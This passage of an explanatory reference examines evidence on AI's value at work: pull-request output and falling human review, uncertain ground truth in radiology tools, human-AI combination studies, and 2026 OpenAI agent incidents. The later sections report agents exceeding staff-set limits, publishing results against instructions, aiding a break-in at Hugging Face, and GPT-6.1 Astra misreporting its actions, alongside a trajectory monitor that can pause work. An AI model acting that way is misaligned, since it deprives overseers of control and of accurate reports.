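To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it. By April 2026, it was about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, according to the researchers' preferred estimate. However, developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the size of the effect depends on the method. When the effect was estimated as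 a single average jump, the simplest calculation gave 42%, while two stricter ones gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used large, mature projects, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to.

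### Why more code is not more value

When a company sets a target for pull requests, its engineers could meet it by splitting each change in two, without doing any more work. He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the increase came more from new features and bug fixes than from routine maintenance. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The engineers seem to have written more real code, but these checks cannot show whether anyone needed it.

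Bug fixes make it hard to tell from pull requests whether AI is helping. Suppose an engineer uses AI to add a feature, the feature contains a bug, and she uses AI again to fix it. She has opened two pull requests, while a colleague who wrote the feature correctly the first time has opened one. The company's data did not show whether the additional fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. Engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with another feature, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

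The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

By those figures, there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 in the earlier period. People commented on roughly 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they were doing more careful review than before. But the number that no person had reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99.

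This may do no harm if the automated reviewers are good. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But engineers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and that may take longer when nobody has read the code. An AI reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, much as drones running the same software may fail in the same conditions.

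Other projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so a few very active people may have caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI-written changes were detectable, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of 239 people in which 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

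A developer may be right that AI helps her but wrong about whether it helps her team, because she notices the time she saves writing code while a colleague spends extra time reviewing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after adjusting for their size. A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure that delay.

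### When the answer key is uncertain

A software developer can at least run a program to see whether it works. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, often have no quick way to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Hospital managers therefore tend to rely on the accuracy figures that come with an AI tool.

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how 23 managers at a large American hospital, mostly practising radiologists, evaluated five such tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

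The reported accuracy measured how often a tool agreed with its "ground truth", the answers that developers use to train and score it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) explain in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that the term ordinarily means information that objective evidence has shown to be true. But the ground truth for these tools was image labels from qualified experts, and experts often disagree.

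One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors manage growth disorders. Radiologists estimate it by matching the X-ray to the closest image in a reference book. They use different books and methods, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No further test can settle which answer is right. Another tool outlined brain tumours, whose edges are often hard to see.

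A high score can be much less impressive when the labels used to calculate it are uncertain. Suppose a tool sorts images into normal and abnormal and agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but the labels are right only 85% of the time. The tool is right 90% of the time if it disagrees only with wrong labels, and 80% of the time if it disagrees only with correct ones. Its accuracy is therefore somewhere between 80% and 90%, but we can't tell where from the agreement rate alone.

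The managers' own trials had a similar problem, because they compared the tools with the judgement of the hospital's radiologists, who were also uncertain. A bone-age tool trained on one group's labels could disappoint doctors who used a different reference book, although neither was clearly wrong. Harry Collins described the same circularity in physics, where people need to know the right answer before they can tell whether the instrument works. With breast cancer, doctors can avoid this problem by comparing a tool's answers with biopsies and patients' later records.

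Lebovitz and colleagues describe how radiologists cope with uncertainty by combining an image with other information and with habits of looking that they have learned from experience and cannot fully put into words. The tools were trained on the experts' final answers, which contained little of this. Working out what was missing helped the managers better understand what each tool could be used for.

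### What the lung radiologists did

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), the same researchers observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to detect lung cancer, detect breast cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tool often disagreed with the doctor's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left doctors less certain than before.

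Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's answers in their final decisions. When the tool's answer differed from theirs, they tried to work out how it related to what they had seen, and were prepared to change their minds. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". A radiologist might, for example, return to a spot the tool had marked, look for a feature that could have triggered the mark, and decide whether that feature mattered. The radiologists had to work this out themselves because the tool could not answer questions.

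In the other two departments, doctors usually ignored the tool or accepted its answer without much thought. Either habit makes the tool nearly useless as a second opinion, because the doctor isn't weighing its answer against their own judgment.

Checking the tool's findings took time that the lung radiologists could hardly spare. If a doctor reads 50 scans a day, the tool's findings differ from the doctor's on ten, and each difference takes three minutes to resolve, the tool adds half an hour to the day. A manager who measured only speed would conclude that the tool was harming the department, even if it helped doctors miss fewer tumours.

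The researchers were studying how doctors worked, and they did not show that the lung radiologists made more accurate diagnoses. The other doctors may have been right to ignore their tools, since the managers in the earlier study had been disappointed by tools for breast imaging and bone age. Interrogating a tool is worth the effort only if the tool is right often enough when its result differs from the doctor's.

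A doctor can also feel helped by a tool because her own skill or attention has declined, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists.

### Better than a person alone, worse than the machine alone

People usually ask whether they do better with AI than without it. An organisation also has to ask whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, using 370 results from 106 experiments.

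People working with AI generally did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The shortfall was small but statistically clear, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to fall short in tasks where people made decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as writing text.

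Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases, an AI alone in 90%, and the two together in 83%. The doctor will correctly feel that the AI has helped, even though she overrules it too often when it is right.

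This is no reason to remove people whenever an AI has the higher average. A good division of the work can beat both the person and the machine, as the example at the start of this reference showed. Most experiments show someone the AI's answer to every question and ask for a final decision, so people can't divide the work that way. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed also appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most people had used AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

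Newer experiments partly support this. AI helped people at Procter & Gamble create product ideas, but its wrong answers often misled the physicians in Pakistan and the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

### OpenAI suspends its own agent

Companies that build AI agents also use them, so they have to judge whether an agent is helping their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended a model that could work by itself for very long periods. A small number of staff had been using it under monitoring.

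The model was clearly useful. It had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture and found a better way to train a small language model in a public competition. It had been told to report the competition result only in OpenAI's internal chat, but it also published the result on a public website, as the competition's rules specified. OpenAI found other cases in which the model had kept pursuing a goal past limits its staff had set. Earlier models had tended to give up and return to the user.

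A user who looked only at the results might have been delighted with this agent, whose persistence solved hard problems but also led to the unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these actions. Its staff found them by watching the model in use, and the company then withdrew access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, because steps that each look harmless can together produce an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and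 reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

This is reasonable but limited evidence that the safeguards improved. The replays covered only problems that OpenAI already knew about. The model also did not always behave the same way the second time, so some of the improvement could have been luck. OpenAI itself decided which misses were minor. The weeks without a known breach are reassuring only if the monitor would have detected one.

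The monitor also has the familiar problem of false alarms. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Unlike the designers of Auto-GCAS, OpenAI cannot calculate the last safe moment to step in, and users who see many false alarms may stop checking before they tell the agent to continue.

OpenAI made more decisions like this over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and stopped any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. By the time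 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a pause in some of its work on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. But each was judging its own product, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

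### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking first.

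Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. Jain said it was hard to balance getting an agent to push through obstacles with keeping it within its limits.

Inaccurate reports are especially harmful to a user's judgement. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time they had saved even though they could read the code the AI had written. Someone who gives an agent a task lasting several hours may see little more than the result and the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a step that the agent had no permission to take, the user will think the task went well and will probably trust the agent more next time. In a questionnaire, users could rate GPT-6.1 as more helpful than its predecessor for the same reason that OpenAI held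 it back.

OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the following month, which suggests that it took the test results seriously. Outsiders would need to see the results to judge whether that decision was right, or whether the company had set the right standard for the models it did release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and build later versions on the same underlying model, with further training to reward the right behaviour.

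A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model follows users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets. That claim does not cover whether the model stays within the limits of a task or reports honestly on it. An organisation considering the model for long tasks would learn more from its scores on the tests that had stopped GPT-6.1's release.

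<!-- Editor: no page supplied for this section covers Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). That passage is written from general knowledge of the published paper and needs checking against it. No newer meta-analysis was supplied either. -->
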